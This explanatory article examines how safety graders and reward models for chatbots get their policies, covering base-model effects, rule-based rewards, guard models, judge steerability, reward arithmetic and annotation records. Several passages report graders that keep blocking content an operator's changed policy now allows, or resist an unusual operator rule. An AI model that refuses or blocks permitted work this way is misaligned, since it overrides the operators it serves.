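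Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their base models, so the researchers also trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. They scored the full vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the gap.

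A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap with the others did not close even at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values as well.

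These are general values, and the study didn't test how reward models judge whether a reply is harmful. It isn't obvious how a preference for "love" over "freedom" would affect the score of the chatbot that changes the subject. A grader that favored harmony might score changing the subject above a rebuttal, or it might favor a reply that defends the people the remark insulted.

The figure of 100,000 comparisons doesn't carry over to safety either. Annotators may agree more about dangerous replies than about ordinary ones, so fewer comparisons could be enough to override the base model. But a dataset of that size might contain only a few comparisons where a chatbot changes the subject, and the base model could still determine the outcome in those cases. A developer who switches to a newer base model and keeps the same labels should therefore not assume that the policy has stayed the same.

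### Splitting a policy into yes-or-no statements

In 2024 OpenAI tried a way of scoring replies that relied less on annotators' comparisons. It did so because annotators had favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to reward that number wherever the user lived. The data would not show why annotators had preferred those replies, because a comparison records only which reply won. OpenAI would have had to collect new comparisons to correct the mistake.

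*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes the alternative. OpenAI broke the policy down into statements that are true or false of a reply, for instance that it threatens the user, insults the user or refers to a safety policy. For each type of request, OpenAI specified which statements made a reply unacceptable, such as those about threats and insults, and which made it only undesirable, such as the one about mentioning a safety policy. A language model then estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a weighted sum of these estimates gave the reply a score. OpenAI set the weights so that replies that better followed the policy would score higher, and added this score to the one from an ordinary reward model.

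With this method, a developer could handle the hotline case by adding a statement such as "The reply gives a phone number when the user's country is unknown" with a negative weight. Annotators would not have to redo any work, and anyone reviewing the grader could see the rule.

The weights are policy decisions too. One of OpenAI's statements is that a reply contains judgmental language criticising the user's request or values, and a firm rebuttal to a racist remark could easily count. Suppose this statement has a weight of −1, demeaning a group has a weight of −5, and no statement covers changing the subject. If the model assigns a 60% probability that a rebuttal is judgmental, the rebuttal scores −0.6, while changing the subject scores 0. Each statement seems reasonable by itself, but together they favour the chatbot that lets the remark pass.

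The statements mostly describe what a reply contains, not whether it breaks the policy, so they could make a grader stricter than people's own verdicts, as in Balagopalan's experiment. Weights can reduce this effect because a reply can still pass despite a minor fault, but someone still has to check the final scores against people's verdicts on whole replies.

### How developers train a model to read policies

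A general language model can read a policy without special training, but it has also learned what its maker considers unsafe. Developers of policy-reading guard models therefore try to teach these models that the correct label depends on the policy they receive.

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from its gpt-oss models, which reason before they answer. According to Alloula's paper, OpenAI trained them further with reinforcement learning on an internal task of labelling content under policies.

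Ant Group has published more about its method. Its developers showed *SingGuard* the same content under different policies and recomputed the label each time. If a chatbot changed the subject, for example, its reply would be labelled "safe" under a policy that permits such replies and "unsafe" under one that forbids them. A model that ignored the policy could not get both right. The developers widened some rules, narrowed others, added exemptions, and sometimes removed all but one rule. They also varied the wording and titles so that the model could not rely on familiar category names. They used other language models to generate new rules and check whether the resulting labels followed from them.

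The full dataset had about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 with images. More than a million included written reasoning that went through the policy one rule at a time. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, 80% of the reward was for the correct verdict and 20% for naming the correct rule. The developers excluded the first word of each answer, a snap verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", from this stage because they had noticed that the model otherwise tended to use its reasoning to justify that verdict instead of checking it.

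They then tested the model on 2,000 examples, 500 for each kind of policy change. The table compares *SingGuard*, when it reasons before answering, with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

| Policy change | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | *SingGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule forbids content that used to be safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| The old rule is gone, but a new one forbids the content | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
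| The rule that forbade the content is gone | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| The content was safe and still is | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

The training made the model better only at enforcing prohibitions. It became much better at applying new ones, but still missed 43% of newly forbidden content. When a rule was removed, it did slightly worse than the general model and still blocked 28% of what the policy now allowed. This training would help an operator who wants a stricter policy than usual, but not one who wants a more permissive policy.

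Roblox, the online gaming platform, used a different mixture of data. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned a Llama model into Roblox Guard in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They kept the original categories and definitions of three public safety datasets and treated each category as a separate task, so that the model would learn to work with different policies. They also gave Roblox's own policy to a language model, which wrote prompts meant to make a chatbot break it. Three other models answered these prompts, and further models labelled the answers.

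The researchers tested Roblox Guard on 2,872 examples that Roblox's policy experts had labelled. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are violations) with recall (the share of violations that the grader flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The full model scored 79.6%. A version trained on three other sets of rules, but not on the examples generated from Roblox's policy, scored 20.3%, even though the test supplied Roblox's categories. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 66.3%.

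The omitted examples made up about 174,000 of the 384,000 training examples, so some of the decline may come from having less data. But that can't explain most of it, because the score on BeaverTails, one of the public datasets, fell by only two points. On this evidence, the model learned Roblox's policy largely from examples, much as an ordinary guard model would, although Nandwana and colleagues say it adapts to new policies without retraining.

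### Thirteen graders and a changed policy

Alloula and colleagues tested more directly whether graders follow a policy that differs from what they have learned. They used 13 models, which they call judges. Ten were general models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three were trained for safety classification: Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

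The basic policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Neutral information about most of these subjects was safe. Annotators had recorded the category and severity of each item separately, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under a changed policy without collecting new labels. They gave the judges five different instructions:

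- No policy, only the request to classify content as safe or unsafe.
- The basic policy.
- Policy A, under which anything about self-harm is safe and anything about sex is unsafe.
- Policy B, under which any mention of the listed subjects is unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm.
- An absurd policy, under which only ball sports are unsafe.

The researchers measured steerability as the share of verdicts that changed when the policy changed. The main test used 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and they repeated it on a smaller English set and on part of a public benchmark.

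Removing the basic policy changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher with the policy. A developer therefore can't tell from a good score on a conventional policy whether the grader is reading it. The judges may still have been following the text, because even a judge that followed it perfectly would get the same result if it had already learned similar rules.

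Policies A and B test whether judges follow the policy they are given. Following them required the judges to change over 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed only 5%. Accuracy fell by as much as 15 percentage points. Judges that were more steerable under one policy were usually more steerable under the other, with GPT-5.2 consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability was not reliably connected to accuracy, so a developer who picks the most accurate judge may get one that barely responds to a new policy.

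The ball-sports policy tested whether the judges were bad at following instructions in general. Most classified over 95% of a set of sports and non-sports texts correctly. Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse, perhaps because their safety training had made them less flexible. The researchers then applied the same policy to the multilingual prompts. None of these mentioned sport, so even the harmful ones counted as safe. Most judges followed the policy, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got between 15% and 45% wrong. A company might well want a model to refuse an instruction that makes every harmful request "safe", but the same resistance is a problem when an operator has a good reason for an unusual rule.

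Judges also used new facts better than new rules. When the researchers explained recent slang and events in the English prompts, the average F1 score rose by 0.06, or about 10%. Adding a glossary of coded insults to a written policy may therefore help, even if changing the policy's rules has little effect on the grader.

In the last experiment, the researchers removed the words "safe" and "unsafe" and asked judges to sort the same content into categories 1 and 2. Steerability more than doubled, but the effect on accuracy was less consistent, as the table shows. The accuracy figures are averages across the two categories, so guessing would give 50%.

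| Material | Policy A, "safe" or "unsafe" | Policy A, "1" or "2" | Policy B, "safe" or "unsafe" | Policy B, "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | 57.5% | 68.1% | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Multilingual prompts with replies | 68.9% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| English prompts | 62.5% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| English prompts with replies | 66.8% | 69.0% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Public benchmark (with its own versions of A and B) | 80.2% | 82.7% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

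Neutral names improved accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, but in one they reduced it to chance. A judge can change many verdicts without becoming more accurate. The neutral version also had a simpler layout, which assigned each kind of content directly to a category instead of first giving it a severity level. Some of the benefit may come from that layout, which a developer could use without hiding what the task is about.

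The comparison between 5% and 15% probably exaggerates how often the judges failed to adjust to a new policy. The 15% assumes that a judge gave the correct verdict under the basic policy, but average accuracy on the multilingual prompts was only 67%. If a judge had already marked a neutral question about sex as unsafe, its verdict would not need to change under Policy A. Still, the same judges changed more than twice as many verdicts on the same prompts once the words "safe" and "unsafe" were removed, so mistakes under the basic policy can't explain the whole shortfall.

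### Whether users end up with a frontier lab's policy

Alloula and colleagues conclude that people who intend to apply their own policy will end up applying "the policy of one of the frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced models. If that is right, an operator could write a careful policy, include it in every prompt, and still have almost no influence on the grader's verdicts.

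The experiment shows that the judges had learned a boundary between safe and unsafe that a written policy only partly moved. It did not compare that boundary with any lab's published rules, and a model's learned policy can differ from what its maker wrote down. The boundary also varies between models and languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge in Korean but only seventh in Japanese, which would be odd if it were applying one coherent policy from Anthropic. Operators who use such a judge get whatever the base model learned, including mistakes that the lab would not endorse.

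The judges may also have done worse because the researchers told them to answer without explaining. Results from *YuFeng-XGuard* suggest that reasoning makes a large difference. Alibaba's researchers tested several models on rules that an online shop might add, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property, and on rules that widened or narrowed existing categories.

| Model | F1, added rules | F1, widened or narrowed rules |
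|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Qwen3-32B, a general model with no special training as a guard model, went from nearly useless to quite good at following changed rules once it could reason, and it beat both models that had that training. The result is stronger because Alibaba designed the tests and had trained its own guard model on similar changes. The main advantage of Alibaba's guard model was that it did almost as well as the reasoning models without their delay.

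Every model in the table also did worse at following a change to an existing category than an added rule. For added rules, 99% of what gpt-oss-safeguard flagged was a violation, but it missed 36% of the violations. For widened or narrowed categories, it caught 95% of violations, but 48% of what it flagged was allowed. This fits Alloula's results, in which a rule about ball sports was easy to follow and a new rule about sexual content was not. A model already has a learned judgment about sex, drugs or hatred, which it lacks for an unfamiliar subject.

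So models trained to read policies stop following the base model's policy only in part, mostly when the operator forbids something new. They also learn what the rules mean from other models' labels. General models from Qwen and other companies labelled much of *SingGuard*'s data, and models from Mistral and DeepSeek labelled Roblox Guard's synthetic examples. A grader trained on such labels might correctly apply an edited policy sentence about changing the subject and still take its idea of what "demeans" someone from the labelling models.

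An operator can also adopt a lab's policy on purpose. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, written as prompts. Anyone can read these and change a sentence they dislike, which is much harder with a boundary inside the base model. But if the new sentence permits something that most models have learned to block, the results for *SingGuard* suggest that editing the text won't be enough. The operator would probably also have to train the grader on examples labelled according to the new sentence, as Roblox did for its own policy.

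## Using the grader's score to train a model

A developer can use a finished grader at four points while making a new model. Suppose a user makes a hateful remark, and the grader scores a rebuttal higher than a change of subject.

- A filter removes examples from the training data. If changes of subject score below the cutoff, the new model has none to imitate.
- A chooser compares several candidate replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains the new model to write replies like the winner.
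- A reward is a score for a reply that the new model writes during reinforcement learning. The training program makes high-scoring replies more likely.
- A release test scores the finished model's replies to a set of prompts. It changes no training data, but a developer who dislikes the result can train the model further or hold it back.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes the safety training behind GPT-5 in fair detail. OpenAI had previously trained models to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new method grades the reply instead, so a question about car thieves' tactics can get a broad overview but no detailed instructions.

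OpenAI first uses a grader as a filter. A reasoning model receives a prompt and the written policy for that subject, and drafts a reply. A judge model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe drafts. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining drafts, without the policy in the prompt.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1, and OpenAI multiplies the scores:

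reward = helpfulness × safety

When the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, a reply that scores 0 for safety earns nothing, however helpful it is. Suppose a full but borderline answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, while a cautious overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The overview earns 0.6. The full answer earns 0.45 if its safety score is 0.5, but 0.63 if its safety score is 0.7. A modest difference in how severely the grader treats a borderline violation therefore determines which answer the model learns to give.

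The helpfulness score can also decide between responses that the safety policy rates equally. If a rebuttal and a change of subject are both completely safe, the one rated more helpful gets the higher reward. Yuan and colleagues evaluated finished models on a four-point helpfulness scale that gives an off-topic reply 1 and safety education 2. A change of subject would probably get 1 on that scale, and a rebuttal that explained the harm would get 2. If the reward model for helpfulness applies a similar standard, training will favour rebuttals, even though the safety policy doesn't state that preference.

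The paper describes what the two reward models score, but not whose labels OpenAI trained them on or how it chose the scores for borderline violations. The researchers also tested the finished models with prompted judges that applied OpenAI's policies. Good results on those tests mainly show that the models satisfy the policies as OpenAI's own graders apply them.

OpenAI's human evaluation is a better check. Three to five people judged each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgment because OpenAI did not show them its policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% for o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. However, people and graders can agree on which model is safer and still disagree about many individual replies. The evaluation also didn't test how people would judge replies to hateful remarks, since its prompts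 were all about illicit behaviour.

The choice of grader can affect the new model even if the written policy stays the same. In OpenAI's earlier experiments for *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, models trained with larger graders were about as safe as those trained with smaller ones but refused fewer harmless requests. An engineer who picks a small grader to save money may therefore get a chatbot that refuses more harmless requests.

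OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers testing in far more depth than training. OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but the card's short section on training doesn't explain those changes. The main safety benchmark measures how often the model's replies comply with OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI warns that its policies and graders change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards. A better score than last year's could come from a safer model, a more permissive policy or a more lenient grader. OpenAI has also started to run alignment tests that can block a model from wider use inside the company, so a grader's mistake can now affect how a model is used before customers see it.

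Developers disclose even less about filters. OpenAI's public summary of Astra's training data, written for the EU, describes audio and video as "filtered for quality and safety", a phrase that doesn't specify the policy or the grader.

Anthropic is more open about its written policy than about how that policy becomes a score. It published a constitution in January 2026 and called it the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. It also said that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses", so Claude helps choose how future versions of itself will behave. The announcement doesn't specify which version does the ranking, or how often people check or overrule it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists several Claude models among its authors, so earlier models helped to write the policy as well as apply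 it.

Crowd workers still choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The section on these workers covers fair pay and working conditions, but not their guidelines, their number or how Anthropic resolves their disagreements. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the applied policy comes from the crowd workers and how much from Claude's rankings. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to the constitution. But the model was trained to follow the constitution, and if the training and the test share a misreading of it, a model that follows the misreading would still score high.

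### How training magnifies a narrow majority

A model that only maximised its reward could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the version that existed before reinforcement learning. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over replies the new model writes. A larger β gives the reward less influence and keeps the new model closer to the starting one.

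At the best balance, moving a little probability from reply B to reply A can't improve the total. This means that the reward for each reply, minus the penalty for making it more likely, must be the same for both:

score A − β ln(new A / start A) = score B − β ln(new B / start B)

Here "start" and "new" are a reply's probabilities before and after training. Rearranging gives

new A / new B = (start A / start B) × e^((score A − score B) / β)

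So each reply's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score / β).

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer the rebuttal and 45 prefer the change of subject. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rebuttal's score is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The table shows how often the trained model will write the rebuttal if the starting model writes the two replies equally often.

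| Annotators who prefer the rebuttal | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Only β = 1 preserves the annotators' split. Developers usually use values between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). In the paper's example, 80% of annotators prefer one answer, and a model trained at β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

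At β = 0.05, the trained model would change the subject about 2% of the time, although the guidelines permit it and 45% of annotators preferred it. Users could hardly tell this chatbot from one trained on a 95% majority. The 55% majority might also be due to chance. If 100 annotators chose at random, one reply or the other would still get at least 55 votes about 37% of the time, and training would make the model consistently favor that reply.

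The same arithmetic applies to rewards that don't come from comparisons. Suppose both the rebuttal and the change of subject were completely safe, and OpenAI's helpfulness grader gave them 0.5 and 0.3. The gap would again be 0.2, so with this penalty at β = 0.05 the model would again choose the rebuttal 98% of the time.

These figures assume that the reward model fits the votes exactly, that training reaches the best possible balance, and that the model writes only these two kinds of reply. They also assume that nobody rescales the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Real training often stops well short of the best balance, which would weaken the effect.

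The result also depends on how often the starting model writes each reply. If it writes a rebuttal only 5% of the time, the 55% majority raises that to 28% at β = 0.1 and to 74% at β = 0.05. At β = 0.1, the trained model therefore still writes a rebuttal less than half the time, even though most annotators prefer one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which the starting model chooses one reply at least 99% of the time. At β = 1, a 55% majority for the rare reply would raise its probability only from 1% to about 1.2%, and a reply with a starting probability of zero can never appear. The paper calls this "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with two small models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for training without any penalty, where the optimal model always gives the highest-scoring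 reply.

A chooser can magnify a majority even more, because it picks the highest-scoring reply however small the gap. If rebuttals score only 0.001 higher than changes of subject, and the starting model is equally likely to write either, a chooser with four candidates picks a rebuttal unless all four change the subject. That happens 94% of the time, or 99.6% with eight candidates. A filter does the least damage here, because if both kinds of reply pass the cutoff, both stay in the data in their original proportions.

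Slocum and colleagues accept that magnifying a majority, like majority voting, can help when the minority's votes are mistakes. They note that annotators disagreed 37% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error.

To preserve real disagreement, the penalty can be split in two, with one setting for staying close to the starting model and another, α, for variety. In theory, α = 1 preserves a 55–45 split if the starting model is evenly divided. In the experiments, text quality fell at high settings, and a value between the usual one and 1 worked best. The experiments covered chat, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how extra variety would affect safety.

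For the chatbot that changes the subject, the developer has the simpler option of telling annotators to record a tie when the guidelines allow both replies and neither is more helpful. The grader should then give the two replies about the same score, and training will leave the starting model's mix of them roughly unchanged.

### Measuring how annotators use their latitude

The formula shows what training does with the reward model's scores, but those scores may not match the annotators' policy. Buyl and colleagues measured this in 2025 with two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. For every pair of replies, they asked GPT-4o which reply better followed each of 21 principles, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and "The AI should be obedient to the user". GPT-4o could also answer "neither".

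Each pair then falls into one of three classes. The examples compare a rebuttal with a change of subject.

- Consensus means that at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other. This would happen if the principle about racism favoured the rebuttal and every other principle were neutral.
- Conflict means that different principles favour different replies. The principle about racism might favour the rebuttal, while one against being aggressive favoured the change of subject.
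- Indifference means that no principle favours either reply.

Annotators need latitude when principles conflict or favor neither response. Conflicts made up about 15 to 20% of the pairs. When the principles agree, annotators should have nothing left to decide, yet their labels went against the consensus in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

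That word is too strong for what the researchers measured. They borrowed the 21 principles from a different project, and the annotators had never seen them, so a label that opposed the principles could still have followed the annotators' actual instructions. GPT-4o could also be wrong about what a principle requires. When asked for its own preference, it opposed the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus consisted of its own verdicts.

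In one of the paper's examples, a single verdict changes how a choice is classified. A user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor. One reply distinguishes unequal wealth from unequal opportunity, and the other asks whether the user thinks social classes are natural. GPT-4o found that five principles favoured the first reply and that one, on avoiding professional advice, favoured the second. It's hard to see what professional advice has to do with either reply. Without that verdict, the paper would have counted the pair as a consensus and classed the choice made by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which picked the second reply, as "arbitrary".

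The researchers also looked at cases where two principles favoured different replies, and recorded which principle the annotators' choice agreed with. They used these results to give each principle a weight, much as chess ratings turn wins and losses into a ranking. No principle won every time, but in HH-RLHF the annotators put the most weight on rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, which makes sense for labels about harm.

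The researchers measured the discrepancy between two rankings as the percentage of pairs of principles that the rankings put in opposite orders. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 14.3% means that about 30 pairs are reversed. Identical rankings would give 0%, and unrelated ones about 50%. The researchers trained reward models on the human labels, then used them to train language models with reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's discrepancy with the human annotators.

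| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama language model, before reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama language model, after | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral language model, before | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral language model, after | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models reproduced the annotators' priorities fairly well. When PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators judged which reply was safer instead of which was better overall, their priorities differed by 32.1%, about twice the difference made by replacing the annotators with a reward model. The reward models also opposed the consensus less often than people did in HH-RLHF, at about 22%. Presumably, learning from thousands of labels averaged out some individual mistakes.

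The language models ended up much further from the annotators than the reward model did, with discrepancies of 43.9 to 71.2%. Reinforcement learning neither created nor closed this gap. The discrepancies were already 39.1 to 69.0% before training, and all four rose by less than 6 points, which is about the size of the uncertainty in each figure.

The test also may not have captured the language models' policies. The researchers asked each model which of two replies was better and did not examine the replies it would write itself. Reinforcement learning trains a model to write, so its replies could have improved while its answers to this question stayed the same. Some of those answers also look unreliable. Before training, Llama opposed the consensus in 66.1% of cases in HH-RLHF, which is worse than chance. Mistral opposed it in only 8% of cases in HH-RLHF but in 58.7% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Such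 a large difference suggests that the models had difficulty with the comparison task, as well as applying different values.

A developer can use the method and avoid some of its weaknesses by replacing the 21 principles with the sentences of its own guidelines and having people check a sample of the model's verdicts. The developer would then see where the guidelines disagree about which of two responses is better and need an order of priority, and where they favor neither response and need another rule or an instruction to record a tie.

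### What survives of an annotator's policy

An annotator might prefer the change of subject because she thinks rebukes make hateful people angrier. She would accept a rebuttal if the user seemed open to persuasion. Her label records her choice, but not her reason or her exception.

Her vote slightly narrows the gap between the reward model's two scores. Buyl's results suggest that the annotators' broad priorities would carry over to the reward model, but that their individual judgments would do so less reliably. On new pairs, the scores from the study's reward models matched people's choices only 75 to 79% of the time. Her exception would survive only if enough other annotators made the same distinction for the reward model to learn it.

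The score's effect depends on how the developer uses it. A filter leaves her preferred reply available if it clears the cutoff. A chooser uses only the order of the scores, so the votes of the 45% who agreed with her have almost no effect. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between scores, but at the usual values of β the result is nearly the same. In both cases, the starting model must sometimes change the subject, or the grader will have no such replies to score.

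The release test produces a percentage that depends partly on her policy. If the safety grader passes both replies, a model that always rebuts a hateful remark gets the same score as one that always changes the subject. Somebody has to read the model's replies to find out which one it learned to give.

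## Recording where the grader's policy came from

A developer can learn from a trained model's replies that it always rebuts hateful remarks, but needs records from every earlier step to learn whose decision that was. The table lists ten of these records.

| Missing record | What nobody can then establish |
|---|---|
| Dated versions of the guidelines | Whether a label follows the current rule or one the developer has dropped |
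| Annotators' questions and the answers | Whether a vendor's supervisor decided cases that the written rules left open |
| Composition of the pool | Whose views filled the gaps in the guidelines |
| Screening tests, including failed candidates' answers | Whether annotators agree because the rules are clear or because the developer hired people who already agreed |
| Individual votes | How many annotators objected to a reply, and which ones |
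| Aggregation rule | Whether "unsafe" means one objection out of three or three out of three |
| Adjudication log | Whether one person repeatedly overruled the annotators |
| Base model, with its exact version | Whether a verdict changed because of new labels or a new base model |
| Labelling models, with versions and prompts | Which company's model decided what counts as unsafe |
| Threshold, with its past values | Whether the grader blocks a reply because of the policy or because of the cutoff |

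A developer can reconstruct some of these later. Anyone who has the votes and the final labels can work out the aggregation rule, and anyone who can run the grader and see its probabilities can find the threshold. But nobody can recover the votes from the labels, since under majority rule "unsafe" could mean two objections or three. An answer that a supervisor gave aloud in a training session is also lost. A developer who can't keep everything should start with the votes, the questions and answers, and a copy of the guidelines each time they change. These take little work to save during the project.

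### What documentation forms cover

Researchers have proposed several forms for describing a dataset. *TEDI* (2025) lists questions for checking a dataset's documentation, including whether it mentions the annotation guidelines, the annotators' training and demographics, and an audit. A developer could answer yes to all of its questions about annotators without revealing any of the rules in the guidelines. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) sets out a machine-readable form for recording who annotated the data, whether people or models, and whether the guidelines contained instructions, rubrics and examples.

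Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a stricter test. They counted guidelines as released only if a reader could realistically repeat the annotation with them. They also scored each annotation task on how much its authors had reported:

score = details reported / details that apply to the task

The full list has 21 details, including recruitment, training, pay, screening, agreement and adjudication. Five of them (age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation) apply only to subjective topics such as hate speech. If 20 details apply to a task and its authors report 12, the score is 60%.

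A safety dataset could score 100% on Kunilovskaya and colleagues' list and still leave out when the guidelines changed, what annotators asked and how each annotator voted. The list also has no entry for a grader's base model or threshold, because they designed it for research papers about human annotation. For models that act as annotators, they recommend reporting the exact model version, prompts, decision rules, sampling settings and how the researchers checked the results.

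### What researchers and companies report

Kunilovskaya and colleagues applied their list to 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, which described 2,667 annotation tasks. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details, after finding that its answers matched a carefully checked sample about as often as two people's answers matched each other.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
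|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Guidelines, in enough detail to repeat the work | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

So a reader can usually find out where the annotators came from but not what rules they followed. The figures are approximate, since people also found it hard to judge whether guidelines were complete. They may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. If a detail is unreported, nobody outside can check it, but as the paper points out, this doesn't mean the work was careless.

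Papers reported less about people's judgments when these were used to evaluate a model than when they went into a dataset. If developers of graders have the same habit, they will know more about the labels that trained a grader than about the labels meant to show that it works. A checklist may not change this. The field's main conferences introduced one around 2022, and reporting improved more slowly afterwards than before.

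Hate speech datasets are closer to what a safety grader learns from. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of them, found that 78, more than half, had no information about annotators' demographics. Only seven recorded annotators' experience with the subject, with social media or with online abuse, although experience of abuse mattered in PluriHarms. The creators of nine datasets had discarded the items that annotators disagreed about. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets on the quality of arguments, found three whose creators had instead excluded annotators who were inconsistent with the others. Because those creators disclosed this, readers know that the exclusions produced some of the agreement.

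Two popular safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, contain prompts and responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", but Oesterling and colleagues report that neither comes with detailed annotation guidelines. BeaverTails also gives categories of harm, such as "Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance". Suppose a response explains how a banned drug affects the body and is labeled "unsafe". The category identifies the subject of the response but not the rule it broke. The guidelines may have forbidden any discussion of drugs, or the annotators may have thought this response made the drug sound appealing. A developer who trains a grader on the dataset adopts one of these rules without knowing which.

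Oesterling and colleagues developed a way to recover part of a missing policy. They had language models draw up a list of 483 concepts from BeaverTails, such as ammunition, that might matter for safety. For each annotator, they fitted a simple model that predicts "unsafe" labels from the concepts in the text, which makes the annotator's apparent rules readable. These models correctly predicted over 80% of the labels that language models gave when acting as annotators. That accuracy is enough to notice that one annotator objects to every mention of weapons, but it leaves many verdicts unexplained. The method also requires each annotator's labels, so it can't separate the annotators' policies in a dataset with only final labels.

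Even a large project can report this more fully. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot responses. It had 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and the vendor set their pay at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. The most useful detail in the paper is that annotators were to follow their own opinions and not an external rubric. A developer who trained a safety grader on these preferences would therefore know that it enforced these annotators' opinions rather than a written policy.

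Companies disclose less than they used to, at least by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed the questions considerably and scored a different set of companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had previously made public.

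Two of the 100 indicators directly concern annotation. A company gets credit for disclosing the instructions it gives to people who produce new training data, and for disclosing their pay, location and protections at work. Both indicators cover only the five largest sources of such data by volume. Safety labels could easily fall outside those five, even if they strongly influence the model. No indicator covers how a company settles annotators' disagreements, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing its aggregation rule.

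### China's annotation standards

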